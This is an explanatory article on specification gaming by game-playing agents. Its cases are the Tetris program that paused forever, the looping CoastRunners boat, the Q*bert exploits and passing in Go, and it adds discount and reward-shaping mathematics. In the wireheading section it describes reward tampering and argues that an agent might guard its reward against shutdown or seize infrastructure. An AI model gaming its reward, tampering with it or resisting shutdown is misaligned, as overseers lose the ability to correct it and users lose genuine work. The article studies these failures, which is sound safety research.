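# Looping, pausing and stalling by reward-exploiting agents in games and simulations

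## Rewards, exploits and what an agent does next

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a game-playing program that paused Tetris when it was about to lose and left it paused. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles instead of finishing the race, because hitting the same few targets repeatedly earned more points.

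Once they had found an easy source of reward, these two agents appear to have kept exploiting it and done nothing else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of ways in which learning systems go wrong, says that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". That leaves open what else the agent does. It might do nothing else, or it might do a great deal to make sure that the reward keeps coming. The difference hardly matters for a boat in a video game, and OpenAI called the boat's circling "harmless and amusing" in that setting. But a capable system that can act on the world outside a game would stop being useful if it did nothing else, and would be dangerous if it acted to secure its reward.

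Both cases are reward exploits, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had already collected around 60 examples in *Specification gaming*, not all of which involve an agent that stays still or moves in circles.

### Reward, policy and return

Here, an agent is a program that acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it observes some or all of the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. The reward is the number that the agent's training or search is meant to increase.

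*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward at every step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. If the grid holds one diamond, an agent that has pushed it into the goal area and kept the rocks out can stand still and collect 1 per step. The agent has done exactly what the designer asked, so standing still is not by itself a sign that anything has gone wrong.

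Rewards arrive over time, so an agent needs some way to compare a little now with a lot later. The usual way is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. In a hypothetical race with three steps left, driving to the finish gives rewards of 0, 0 and 10, while circling gives 3, 3 and 3. With γ = 1, finishing is worth 10 and circling 9. With the same rewards but γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and circling is worth slightly more, 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13. With γ = 0.5, finishing is worth 2.5 and circling 5.25.

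A loop that never has to stop is worth even more. One point per step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Discounting shrinks delayed penalties in the same way, so at γ = 0.99 a penalty of 1 that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 0.37.

"For ever" is rarely literal, though, because rewards stop when an episode ends. An episode is one run of the environment, from a start state to an end or a reset. Designers decide where it ends, and that decision can matter as much as the reward. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents to play old Atari games. They let an episode run for up to 25,000 steps and did not end it when the player lost its first life, since they wanted to allow strategies that span several lives. One agent found such a strategy in Q*bert. It jumped to its death again and again, because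 each jump also killed an enemy and earned enough points to regain the lost life.

The action space is the set of all actions the environment lets the agent take. Murphy's program played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, whose controller has eight buttons, so the program could choose from 2⁸ = 256 button combinations at each video frame. At 60 frames a second, even a few seconds of play allow an astronomical number of sequences. The space is still narrow in the kind of action it allows, since the program can only press buttons on a controller.

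### Learners, breeders and planners

The word "agent" covers three rather different kinds of system in these cases.

The boat learned by reinforcement learning. The algorithm adjusts the agent's policy during play so that actions followed by high reward become more likely and actions followed by low reward become less likely. If training stops and the policy keeps running, the agent continues to favor the actions that were rewarded during training, whether or not it still receives any reward.

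*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares evolutionary search to a horse breeder who pairs the fastest animals. A program makes many slightly different candidates, scores each with a fitness function (for a walking robot, say, the distance it covers before it falls) and builds the next generation from the best. Chrabaszcz and colleagues produced the Q*bert player this way. In each round they made 798 copies of a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters, added random noise to every copy, let each play one episode, and used a weighted average of the top scorers (50 in their main runs) as the starting point for the next round. Candidates don't learn while they play. The search selects them by total score, regardless of which moves earned the points.

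The Tetris program was a planner and did not learn from its score. It started with a short recording of a human player and looked for places in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory where the values tended to rise, because Murphy had assumed that winning always makes some number go up. It then played by searching ahead in an emulator, software that imitates the console and lets a program save the game, try something and go back. It simulated many button sequences, rated the memory that resulted from each, committed to the one that looked best, and repeated the process.

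Of these three agents, only the boat learned from reward in the usual sense, and it is fair to say that it found some easy reward and settled down. In the Q*bert case, it was a search over networks that settled. In the Tetris case, a search that extended only a limited way into the future apparently found nothing better than pausing. Behaviour that looks like contentment in a learner may be something else in a planner, so the three cases are not interchangeable as evidence for what agents generally do once they have their reward.

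### Gaming the score and changing the score

Exploits also differ in what they do to the scoring. Reward gaming leaves the scoring mechanism untouched. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. The height was measured correctly, but a raised bottom face didn't mean that the blocks were stacked.

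Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learners, includes a gridworld with a tile that lets an agent alter its own sensors. After the agent steps on the tile, it can make every later observation come with a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. This is more than the agent could earn through any amount of ordinary play in that grid.

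*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a compact notation for the difference between gaming a reward and tampering with it. Let ř be the reward that an evaluator sends, such as a chess judge's 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent receives r = d(ř), where d is any change to the signal on the way. With accurate sensors, d(ř) = ř. If the agent has rigged its sensors, d(ř) = 1 whatever the judge sends. An agent that games its reward leaves d alone and tries to increase ř. Tampering can also happen earlier in the process, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. An agent may change the program that turns information about the world into a number, or it may feed that program false information.

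Wireheading means getting high reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to send current through electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, and pressed it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep. Usage varies. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of "reward hacking", a wider term for exploits, but distinguishes it from the rest because a more careful reward can fix gaming, while preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

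In nearly all the game cases, the agent gamed its reward rather than tampering with it. The boat did not alter the counter that added up its points, and the Tetris program did not rewrite the objective it was searching with. This is largely to be expected because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, an agent in a sandboxed simulator cannot affect its task specification. Everitt and colleagues likewise judged that the reinforcement learning agents of their time were mostly incapable of serious tampering.

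The line between gaming and changing the mechanism is not always clear. After finishing the first level, a second Q*bert agent jumped around until a bug made the platforms blink and the score climb towards a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug. It is debatable whether triggering a bug counts as changing the mechanism, but under the definition above it is gaming, because the game's code stayed the same. Some versions of Super Mario have a more serious flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code just by making the right moves, so a capable agent could in principle set the score directly.

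In the clearest simulated cases of tampering, researchers deliberately made it possible, as with the special tile. In a recent example, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a signal modelled on bodily need and could relieve it themselves. They did so and ended their episodes with the task unsolved, although solving it was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked.

Inferring how a wireheading AI system would behave from the paused Tetris game is therefore reasoning by analogy, and it needs a defence. The differences between game exploits and wireheading do not all point the same way. The boat had to keep driving to earn each point, while an agent that has fixed its sensor at the maximum need not do anything, so it would, if anything, be more idle than the boat. But nobody inside the boat's game could repair the scoring rule or switch the boat off, whereas an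 agent that tampers with a reward its designers care about has people around it who can do both.

### The idle view, the protective view and three readings of the cases

The idle view is that an agent in control of its reward would stop acting on the world, leaving its designers with a machine that is harmless but no longer useful. Once the reward signal is at its maximum, no further action can raise it, so the agent has nothing to gain by acting. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, mentions in passing that wireheading could be benign if it led the AI to stop doing anything.

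On one view, a reward-exploiting agent would gather resources and guard its reward against interruption, because its return is a sum over future steps and someone might restore the sensor or shut the machine down before most of those steps occur. According to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), successful and stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may have an incentive to take over the process that supplies its reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports their conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

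The agents that paused and circled might bear on this disagreement in three ways. They may be small examples of the idleness that the idle view predicts. They may have paused or circled because their action space was narrow and the game offered nothing else that would have helped. Or they may have done so out of habit or error, because training reinforced a routine or a search got stuck, in which case they reveal little about what a more competent agent would do. Telling these readings apart requires knowing what exploiting agents do when they have more actions available and what they do when something threatens their reward, and the Tetris pause and the boat race alone don't show either.

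## Agents that paused, passed or waited to avoid losing

*Specification Gaming Examples*, the public list that accompanies the article by Krakovna and colleagues, describes the Tetris case in one line: the program paused indefinitely "to avoid losing". This is a fair description of what happened on the screen, but Murphy's program had no penalty for losing and no representation of a lost game, so the pause must have had another cause. Murphy presented the work at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers in computer science, but told the audience that it was entirely real and described the method in enough detail to make a good guess at the cause.

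### How the program worked out what winning is

Murphy wrote two programs. The first, learnfun, searches the human recording for rising values in memory.

Looking at one byte at a time is often not enough to track progress. In Super Mario Bros., World 1-4 leads to World 2-1, so the level number drops when the player advances to a new world. The pair (world, level) goes up if pairs are compared by world first and then by level when the worlds are tied. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. In Murphy's version, an ordering is a list of memory locations L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ, and memory snapshot A ranks below snapshot B if A has the smaller byte at the first location on the list where the two differ.

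Learnfun builds such a list one location at a time. It picks at random among the locations that it can add without making any snapshot rank below the one before it, skips those that never break a tie, and stops when no more qualify. Different random picks give different lists. Few useful quantities rise through an entire recording (Mario sometimes has to walk left), so besides 50 lists from the whole recording, learnfun builds 3 from each tenth and more from snapshots spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 frames apart.

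Each ordering then gets a weight. Let VF(M) be the position of snapshot M among all the different values the ordering took during the recording, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight is VF(last snapshot) − VF(first snapshot), or zero if that is negative, so an ordering that starts low and ends high gets a large weight.

Many values in a game's memory increase whether or not the player is winning, such as the number of frames that have passed and the current position in the background music. Among the orderings that learnfun found for Tetris, Murphy noticed what appeared to be frame counters, which showed perfectly smooth "progress" throughout the recording.

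### How it chose buttons

The second program, playfun, plays the game. Murphy first had it try all 256 button combinations at every frame and keep the best, but Mario at most twitched in place because one frame is too short for a button press to make much difference. So Murphy cut his own inputs into pieces of 10 frames, a sixth of a second each, and had playfun build its button sequences from those. This limited playfun to roughly what Murphy had pressed, plus some variations that swapped left with right or Start with Select.

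Playfun keeps 40 candidate futures, button sequences 50 to 800 frames long (up to about 13 seconds). In each round it takes the first 10 frames of every future as a possible next move. It tries each move in the emulator, follows it with each of the 40 futures, and compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start. Choosing a sixth of a second of play therefore takes about 1,600 simulated continuations. On Murphy's desktop machine, an hour of computing produced around 16 seconds of gameplay.

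Playfun scores a move using only the futures in which the orderings go up, so the score can never fall below zero. This matters for the Tetris result because a move that leads to certain defeat only stops gaining positive values and doesn't receive a large negative one. The futures themselves get a separate score that counts falls as well as rises, and the program discards or replaces the worst of them after each round.

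Murphy remarks that even a death is no obvious loss by these measures, because the memory hardly changes until the game puts the player back at an earlier point. In one case, after clearing World 1-2 for the first time, Mario jumped straight into the first small pit of World 1-3. Murphy explains that going back one screen was only a small setback, the number of lives wasn't part of the objective, and the other futures were probably making no progress.

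While developing the program, Murphy sometimes saw the sequence "press no buttons" gain so much weight that all 40 futures consisted of waiting. The frame counters and the music cursor went up even when nothing happened, and the objective counted this as improvement. Murphy capped the weights and reserved a few futures for sequences chosen regardless of weight. This reduced the bias towards doing nothing, but the counters that caused it stayed in the objective.

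### The Tetris game

Murphy tuned the program on Super Mario Bros. and then ran it on other games with the same settings. The Tetris result comes from the first run on that game.

The program began badly, flicking in and out of the menus for several seconds. It copied its inputs from Murphy's recording, which included the Start button because Murphy needed it to get through the menus. During play, Start also pauses the game. If the recording had begun with the first falling piece, the program might never have been able to pause.

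Once pieces were falling, the program placed them terribly, "worse than random" in Murphy's words. Murphy suspects this was because Tetris gives a few points for every piece that lands. Some of the learned orderings seem to have included the score, so the quickest way to raise it was to drop each piece as soon as possible, wherever it fitted. Clearing a line takes several well-placed pieces, so those points come later. The play became slightly more sensible as the stack neared the top, probably because some of the simulated futures now reached the end of the game, but by then it was too late. The program cleared no lines, and just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed Start to pause and didn't press it again.

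Murphy doesn't explain this pause separately, but says that a similar pause in Bubble Bobble probably counted as modest progress because memory locations such as the music cursor kept advancing. If the same was true in Tetris, the program's last choice was between futures in which the game ended and the gains stopped, and futures in which the game stayed paused while some value in memory kept rising. Scores couldn't go below zero, so even a tiny gain was enough to make pausing the better option. The program could therefore have chosen to pause without detecting the end of the game.

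This reconstruction is based on one run, and nobody seems to have checked which bytes were rising while Tetris was paused, but it fits everything Murphy reports about the scoring.

### Other games, other endings

The same program behaved quite differently in Bubble Bobble, where the player controls a small dinosaur that traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. Starting the game takes two presses of Start, and the second ended up among the copied inputs, which let the program pause the game. At first the program wasted lives, apparently because dying quickly returned the dinosaur to the corner where it reappears. On its last life it played carefully, and when monsters closed in it paused the game for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds. Then it unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. It reached level 5, further than Murphy's own recording went.

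The pause gave the program more time to search, much as a human player might pause to think. While the monsters stood still, the program kept discarding possible futures and replacing them with new ones. It got about a hundred rounds of search for a single position and eventually found a sequence that got the dinosaur out of trouble.

The Tetris pause may have begun the same way. With the stack at the top of the screen, there may have been no sequence of buttons that would have saved the game, so the search could have gone on indefinitely without finding a reason to unpause. In that case, the program was still generating and testing possible futures while the screen was frozen. The comparison is incomplete, though, because Murphy stopped the Bubble Bobble run partly for pausing more and more, and it's unclear whether its later pauses would also have ended in a good move.

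In Pac-Man, the program was good at dodging ghosts, and would even run straight at them when its search showed that they would turn in time. But it didn't eat the dots methodically, and eventually it was so far from the remaining ones that none of the futures it searched reached any. The game had no timer and no other objective, so the program had nothing within reach to gain. It ran into the ghosts and died on the first level with 13 dots left.

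So a lack of reachable reward did not by itself make this program stop and wait. Murphy doesn't mention whether Start was among the Pac-Man inputs, so we can't tell whether the program could have paused to save itself and didn't, or had no way to pause.

In Murphy, in *Learnfun and Playfun*, a later talk, the method is said to work on dozens of games without modification.

The program also found ways to avoid losing without waiting. *Specification Gaming Examples* records that in a hockey game in 2014, when the program was about to lose, it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear and forced a draw. Whether it paused or avoided defeat another way depended on what the game and the copied inputs allowed.

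### The Go program that passed

Another well-known case of stalling on the list is a version of AlphaGo that "learns to pass forever if passing is an allowed move". The entry is credited to Xuanyi Chew and dated 2019, but it comes from an earlier talk, *A Funny Thing Happened On The Way to Reimplementing AlphaGo in Go*. In it, Chew (2018) described how four programmers rebuilt AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, in the programming language Go.

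AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. A neural network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses both to pick a move. The games become training data for a new network, which then plays the old one, and the cycle repeats. Unlike Murphy's program, AlphaZero is trained, so a habit of passing would come from its training.

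There is little evidence for the passing habit. The text of Chew's slides covers the training cycle but doesn't mention passing, so the only sources for the claim are the one-line entry, submitted to the list through an anonymous form, and presumably something Chew said or showed on stage. The published code, Gorgonia's *agogo* (2018), has a setting for whether the search should prefer to pass, and the sample tic-tac-toe program sets it not to. The programmers evidently gave passing some thought, but the setting doesn't show what went wrong, if anything did.

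The rules of Go also make this case hard to interpret. A player may pass on any turn, but two passes in a row end the game and the players count the score, so nobody can put off a loss by passing forever unless the opponent keeps playing. White usually receives extra points for moving second, so White wins if both sides pass from the first move. A network that passed as White could therefore have been winning, while the same habit as Black would have been a mistake. Or the program may have lacked the two-pass rule, in which case its games could have gone on forever. The case is weak evidence because the entry fits all of these different behaviours.

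A less famous entry on the same list resembles the Tetris pause more closely. In 2008, Salge and colleagues used a strategy game to evolve computer opponents. Programs that lost matches were more likely to be eliminated, and several evolved ways to crash the game. A crashed match had no loser, so crashing protected a program much as pausing would have.

### When pausing beats playing on

A simplified model makes it easier to see when stalling benefits an agent. The model includes an explicit penalty for losing, which Murphy's program did not have.

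Suppose an agent can place one more piece for a reward of +1, after which it loses the game at the next step, for −100, and the episode ends. It can also pause, which pays nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99:

Playing on: 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98

Pausing forever: 0

The agent should pause and never resume, because the loss shrinks the longer the agent delays it. Pausing for 100 steps and then playing on is worth about −36, while pausing for 1,000 steps first is worth close to zero.

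If each paused step carries a penalty of c, pausing forever is worth −c/(1 − γ), or −100c at γ = 0.99. Playing on is better only if 100c is more than 98, so c has to exceed 0.98, which is nearly as large as the reward for placing a piece. A small time penalty of, say, 0.1 per step would not change the agent's behaviour.

More generally, if the last move earns g and the loss costs L, the agent stalls whenever

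c < (1 − γ)(γL − g)

The per-step penalty needed to get the agent playing again depends heavily on the discount factor. With the same rewards and γ = 0.999, a penalty of about 0.1 is enough, because an endless series of small penalties adds up to a large discounted total. With γ = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 8.9.

A time limit may not help either. Suppose the episode ends after 100 steps and the designer counts running out of time as a loss, with the same penalty of 100. At γ = 0.99, an agent that pauses until then can expect a discounted return of about −37, which is much better than −98.

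The model assumes that the loss is certain, which it was in Tetris but not in Bubble Bobble. An agent has no reason to stay paused once it finds a way of playing on that is worth more than waiting. If it can search for one while it waits, as Murphy's could, it has a good reason to pause first and play later.

Murphy's program also differs from the model in that it was in effect given a small reward for waiting, if rising counters made a paused game look like progress. In the model, a reward of 0.01 per step makes pausing forever worth +1. The agent would then prefer pausing to playing on from any position where playing on was worth less than that, even if losing carried no penalty. If the program paused because a counter such as the music cursor kept rising, it would be an overinterpretation to call the pause an attempt to guard a score.

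### Tetris without a pause button

Another way to prevent the stall is to remove the program's ability to pause. Murphy found the Start button annoying and considered banning it, but was reluctant because it had been useful in Bubble Bobble. Murphy's alternative was to let the search skip a turn, so the program could look for better futures without pressing anything. In a hopeless Tetris position, the program might then have stalled by repeatedly skipping turns in the search instead of pausing the game.

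Antithesis, a company that tests software by feeding it large numbers of varied inputs, took away its system's option to pause. Its engineers practise on old Nintendo games, and in 2026 the company published an account of its long attempt to beat the Nintendo version of Tetris. The first version of its system pressed buttons more or less at random, except for the pause button, which it needed to get past the start screen but never pressed during play.

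The system could not send a pause command, so it could not freeze the game as Murphy's program had. It still played badly. The company described the pieces as drifting down like snowflakes, and the system never cleared more than a few lines before losing.

The improvement came from other changes. A new input generator copied the routine of good human players, who rotate a piece, move it to a column and drop it. Later the engineers settled on this score for a position:

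score = −(level + 50) × B² + 10 × D + 30 × lines cleared + 50 × R + game score

B is the number of empty squares trapped under or between pieces, D is the total of how far down the screen each piece came to rest, and R measures how ready the stack is to clear four lines at once. The system reached level 41 in 2020, and in 2026 it got past level 255, after which the level counter returns to 0.

The missing button is only part of the reason the system didn't stall. The system evaluated a position only when a new piece was ready to drop, and it sorted positions by how many pieces had appeared so far, so pausing would have gained it nothing. It also saved promising positions and constantly returned to them, so losing a game set it back very little. Murphy's program could step back only a few hundred frames, so it was much less able to undo a bad stack.

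The system got stuck once, in a way that closely resembles the model. In 2025 it climbed to level 160 and stayed there for hours, run after run. The engineers first blamed a glitch in the game, but their own code was misreading the line counter, so that 1,599 was followed by 1,000. At 30 points per line, clearing one more line looked like a loss of almost 18,000 points, so the search discarded every position in which that line had been cleared. The system never paused the game, and pieces kept falling in every trial. After an engineer corrected the count, the search got through the remaining levels with little trouble.

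## Agents that circled or repeated to collect points

Some agents avoided losing by pausing or passing. Others found a reward they could collect repeatedly, and most of these had to keep moving to collect it.

### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it steered in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared.

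While circling, the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than anyone could earn by completing the course normally. The post gives no actual scores and doesn't say how many training runs ended with the boat circling in the lagoon, so it's hard to tell how easily an agent learns this behaviour.

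This agent kept moving, since a drifting boat would have missed the targets. It also kept hitting other boats, apparently because nothing in the score discouraged that. OpenAI calls the behaviour harmless in a video game but warns that it points to a more general problem with reinforcement learning.

### When circling pays more than finishing

Suppose a loop pays r each time the agent completes it, and one circuit takes T steps. The payments arrive at steps T, 2T, 3T and so on, so the loop is worth

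rγᵀ + rγ²ᵀ + rγ³ᵀ + … = rγᵀ/(1 − γᵀ)

Finishing pays R once, k steps from now, and ends the episode. That is worth γᵏR, so the agent does better by finishing only if

R > rγᵀ⁻ᵏ/(1 − γᵀ)

An agent can either keep circling a loop that gives 3 points every 10 steps or head for a finish line 100 steps away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 28.4 points, so finishing must give more than about 77.5 points to be the better choice. At γ = 0.9, the loop is worth only 1.6 points, but a point earned at the finish line is worth less than 0.00003 at the start, so finishing would have to give about 60,000 points.

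Raising the discount factor, so that the agent values future rewards more, doesn't solve the problem. At γ = 0.999 the threshold rises again, to about 330, because the agent gives nearly full weight to a long series of future circuits. The lowest threshold for this loop is about 77.4, at a discount factor just under 0.99, and even there the reward for finishing has to be about 26 times the reward for a single circuit.

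If circling is better, the agent never leaves, because it faces exactly the same choice after each circuit.

A deadline changes this. Suppose the episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent doesn't discount future rewards. It can circle for 900 steps, earning 270, then use the last 100 to drive to the finish. Circling for those 100 steps would have earned 30, so any finishing reward above 30 is enough to make the boat finish. But it will finish at the last possible moment, however large that reward is. To make it finish earlier, the designer has to give a larger reward for early finishes or penalize time.

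In CoastRunners, crossing the finish line may have earned few or no points. By staying in the lagoon, the boat mainly gave up the targets along the rest of the course.

### The same race on a grid

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, rebuilt the boat race as a very small environment. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall. Four cells carry arrows that point clockwise, and the other four are plain corners. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It earns 3 points for entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point on every step. The episode ends after 100 steps.

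An agent that drives clockwise alternates between arrow tiles and corners, so its rewards alternate between +2 and −1, starting with +2. An agent that repeatedly steps on and off one arrow tile gets the same sequence. Each earns 50 over the episode. Since the rewards match at every step, no discount factor makes laps the better choice. The grid differs from CoastRunners, where looping earned more reward than racing.

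Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of reinforcement learner on the grid, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to earn high reward, but they moved back and forth instead of completing laps. Both did badly on a separate performance measure, hidden from the agents, that counted clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement.

Laps would have earned just as much reward, and Leike and colleagues don't explain why the agents moved back and forth instead. One possible reason is that moving back and forth is easier to learn. The agent needs to know the right move in only two cells, and once it does, learning the other six wouldn't increase its reward.

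The result seems easy to reproduce. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), an agent trained only on the arrow reward discovers the exploit by itself. That project needed ten well-behaved agents to start from, so it had to train them on the hidden measure of progress instead.

Researchers have since turned the grid into a test for language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a text prompt containing a drawing of the board, a list of the rewards and an instruction to maximise reward over 20 steps. The prompt calls the game "Boat Race" but doesn't instruct the model to complete laps, so a model that steps back and forth has arguably followed its instructions.

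### Paying for progress without paying for circles

Leike and colleagues say that one way to understand the flaw in the grid is that its reward is not "potential shaped", a term from 1990s research on reward shaping. Reward shaping adds bonuses for intermediate progress. Without these bonuses, a learner may have to find a rare reward by chance before it can learn anything.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used a shaping reward to teach an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. On any closed loop, the bicycle gets closer to the goal by as much as it gets further away. If a lap includes 30 metres of approach and the reward is 1 point per metre, the agent gains 30 points per lap. With an equal penalty for each metre of retreat, it would gain nothing.

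In another well-known case, a football-playing robot received a bonus for touching the ball, since possession matters in football. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate so that it touched the ball as often as possible.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the bonus, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. It could be minus the distance to the goal, for example. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives a bonus of

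F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the discounted bonuses are added up over T steps, every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends are left:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

Here the last bonus is for step T − 1. With γ = 1, the bonuses around a loop add up to zero because the loop ends where it started.

The cancellation is less obvious when γ is below 1, because an agent can receive a positive bonus for staying still. Suppose an agent is 50 metres from the goal, Φ is minus the distance in metres, and γ = 0.99. If the agent stays where it is, it receives 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5 on every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 50 if it stays forever. An agent that travels to the goal, where the potential is 0, also collects bonuses with a discounted total of 50, as does an agent that circles forever. The bonus adds the same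 amount to every policy from that starting point, so only the original reward can make one policy better than another.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that individual steps around a loop can still give the agent shaping reward, but the agent cannot raise its total return by looping. This corrects a common overstatement, since people sometimes say that a loop generates no shaping reward at all. The guarantee that looping won't raise total return also requires the designer to handle the end of an episode properly, usually by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

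Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of bonus may change which policy is best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The theorem is about the best policy, and an agent may still learn bad behaviour before reaching it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task in which the agent has to avoid lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal gets a bonus of at most 0.12 for a step forward but 0.5 for a step into the lava, because death ends the episode and the potential jumps to zero. Death and success earn the same total bonus over a whole episode, so only the task reward makes death worse. An agent that has not yet learned much about the task reward could easily be drawn towards the lava.

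Potential-based shaping also can't supply a goal that the designer left out. In the boat-race grid, a potential based on position would remove the reward for moving back and forth, but it would give no reward for laps either, since a lap also ends where it started. The designer would still need a separate reward for completing a lap. OpenAI had a similar problem with CoastRunners because it used the game's score as the whole reward, so there was no reward for racing well that a carefully chosen bonus could have preserved.

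A simpler precaution is to reward each milestone only once. The boat could not have kept collecting points in the lagoon if its targets had not reappeared. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions generated by language models, notes that one-time bonuses prevent this but can still change which route an agent takes. Bonuses that repeat at every step are riskier because they can reward an agent for prolonging the run.

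### Loops in Atari games

Several of the best-documented loops come from old Atari games, where the reward is normally the game's own score.

The first Q*bert agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues described in 2018 collected some points normally, then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it repeatedly jumped to its death when an enemy was right next to it, so that the enemy would follow. The paper doesn't give a separate score for this strategy.

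The second agent had a routine that sometimes triggered the bug with the blinking platforms, but it evidently could not trigger the bug at will. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test runs, although the runs differed only in their starting conditions, which included up to 30 steps of doing nothing. One of the three longer training runs listed for Q*bert averaged about 263,000 points with a spread of about 433,000, which a few enormous scores among many ordinary ones would produce.

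The same search also produced repetitive play that didn't score especially well. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent dived to the bottom and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something, until it ran out of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think the search got stuck there because this policy is easy to find and scores far better than random play. Small changes to the network then rarely produce a better policy.

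Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found low-scoring loops of this kind in reinforcement learners. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level. The agent learned to take the same bonus over and over until time ran out and, unlike the boat in the lagoon, never reached a good score.

Toromanoff and colleagues report very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, but they describe only the Bank Heist loop in detail. Their improved agent scored about 77,000 in Elevator Action after 200 million frames of training, compared with 4,387 for random play. The game had no registered world record at the time, so it's unclear how many more points the agent could have scored without looping.

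Reward clipping probably made such loops more attractive during training. It limits every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same learning settings work across many games, but a large bonus then counts no more than a small one. Clipping makes the reward for finishing, R, equal to the reward for a circuit, r, so finishing can be the better choice only if the finish is closer than the end of a single circuit. Toromanoff and colleagues saw a clear effect of clipping in Bowling, where the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one.

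The other feature was the time limit, which ended an episode after five minutes without reward but otherwise let it run for up to 100 hours of play. An agent that earned nothing soon restarted, but one that collected a small bonus every few minutes could continue for days of game time.

Clipping isn't essential, since Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't use it and still found loops.

Toromanoff and colleagues also describe the opposite outcome in Tennis, where random play loses many more points than it wins, so agents learn to do nothing and never serve. Similar training methods can therefore lead an agent to collect points endlessly or to stall, and the result seems to depend largely on whether its early attempts gain or lose points.

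A pinball agent from 2019 scored points by nudging the table rather than using the flippers. It rolled the ball back and forth over a high-scoring switch, nudging gently enough to avoid a tilt. Nudging is legal in the game, as on a real pinball machine. Toromanoff and colleagues observe that several leading algorithms had almost identical scores in Video Pinball because they all reached the 30-minute time limit. Once an agent can keep the ball in play indefinitely, its score depends mostly on how long the researchers let it run.

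### The treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge was long one of the hardest Atari games for learning agents, because rewards are rare and the player must cross many rooms to find them. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) tackled it with a search that needed no neural network in its first phase. The program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, each identified by a shrunken image of the screen and stored with the best route to it. It returns to one of these situations, takes random actions for up to 100 steps, and saves any new situation it reaches. It replaces a stored route when it finds one that scores higher, or that gets the same score in fewer steps.

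Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player collects gems for a short time before the game moves on. A particular sequence of actions triggers a little-known bug that keeps the player in the room indefinitely. Gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing, so the score can grow until the run ends.

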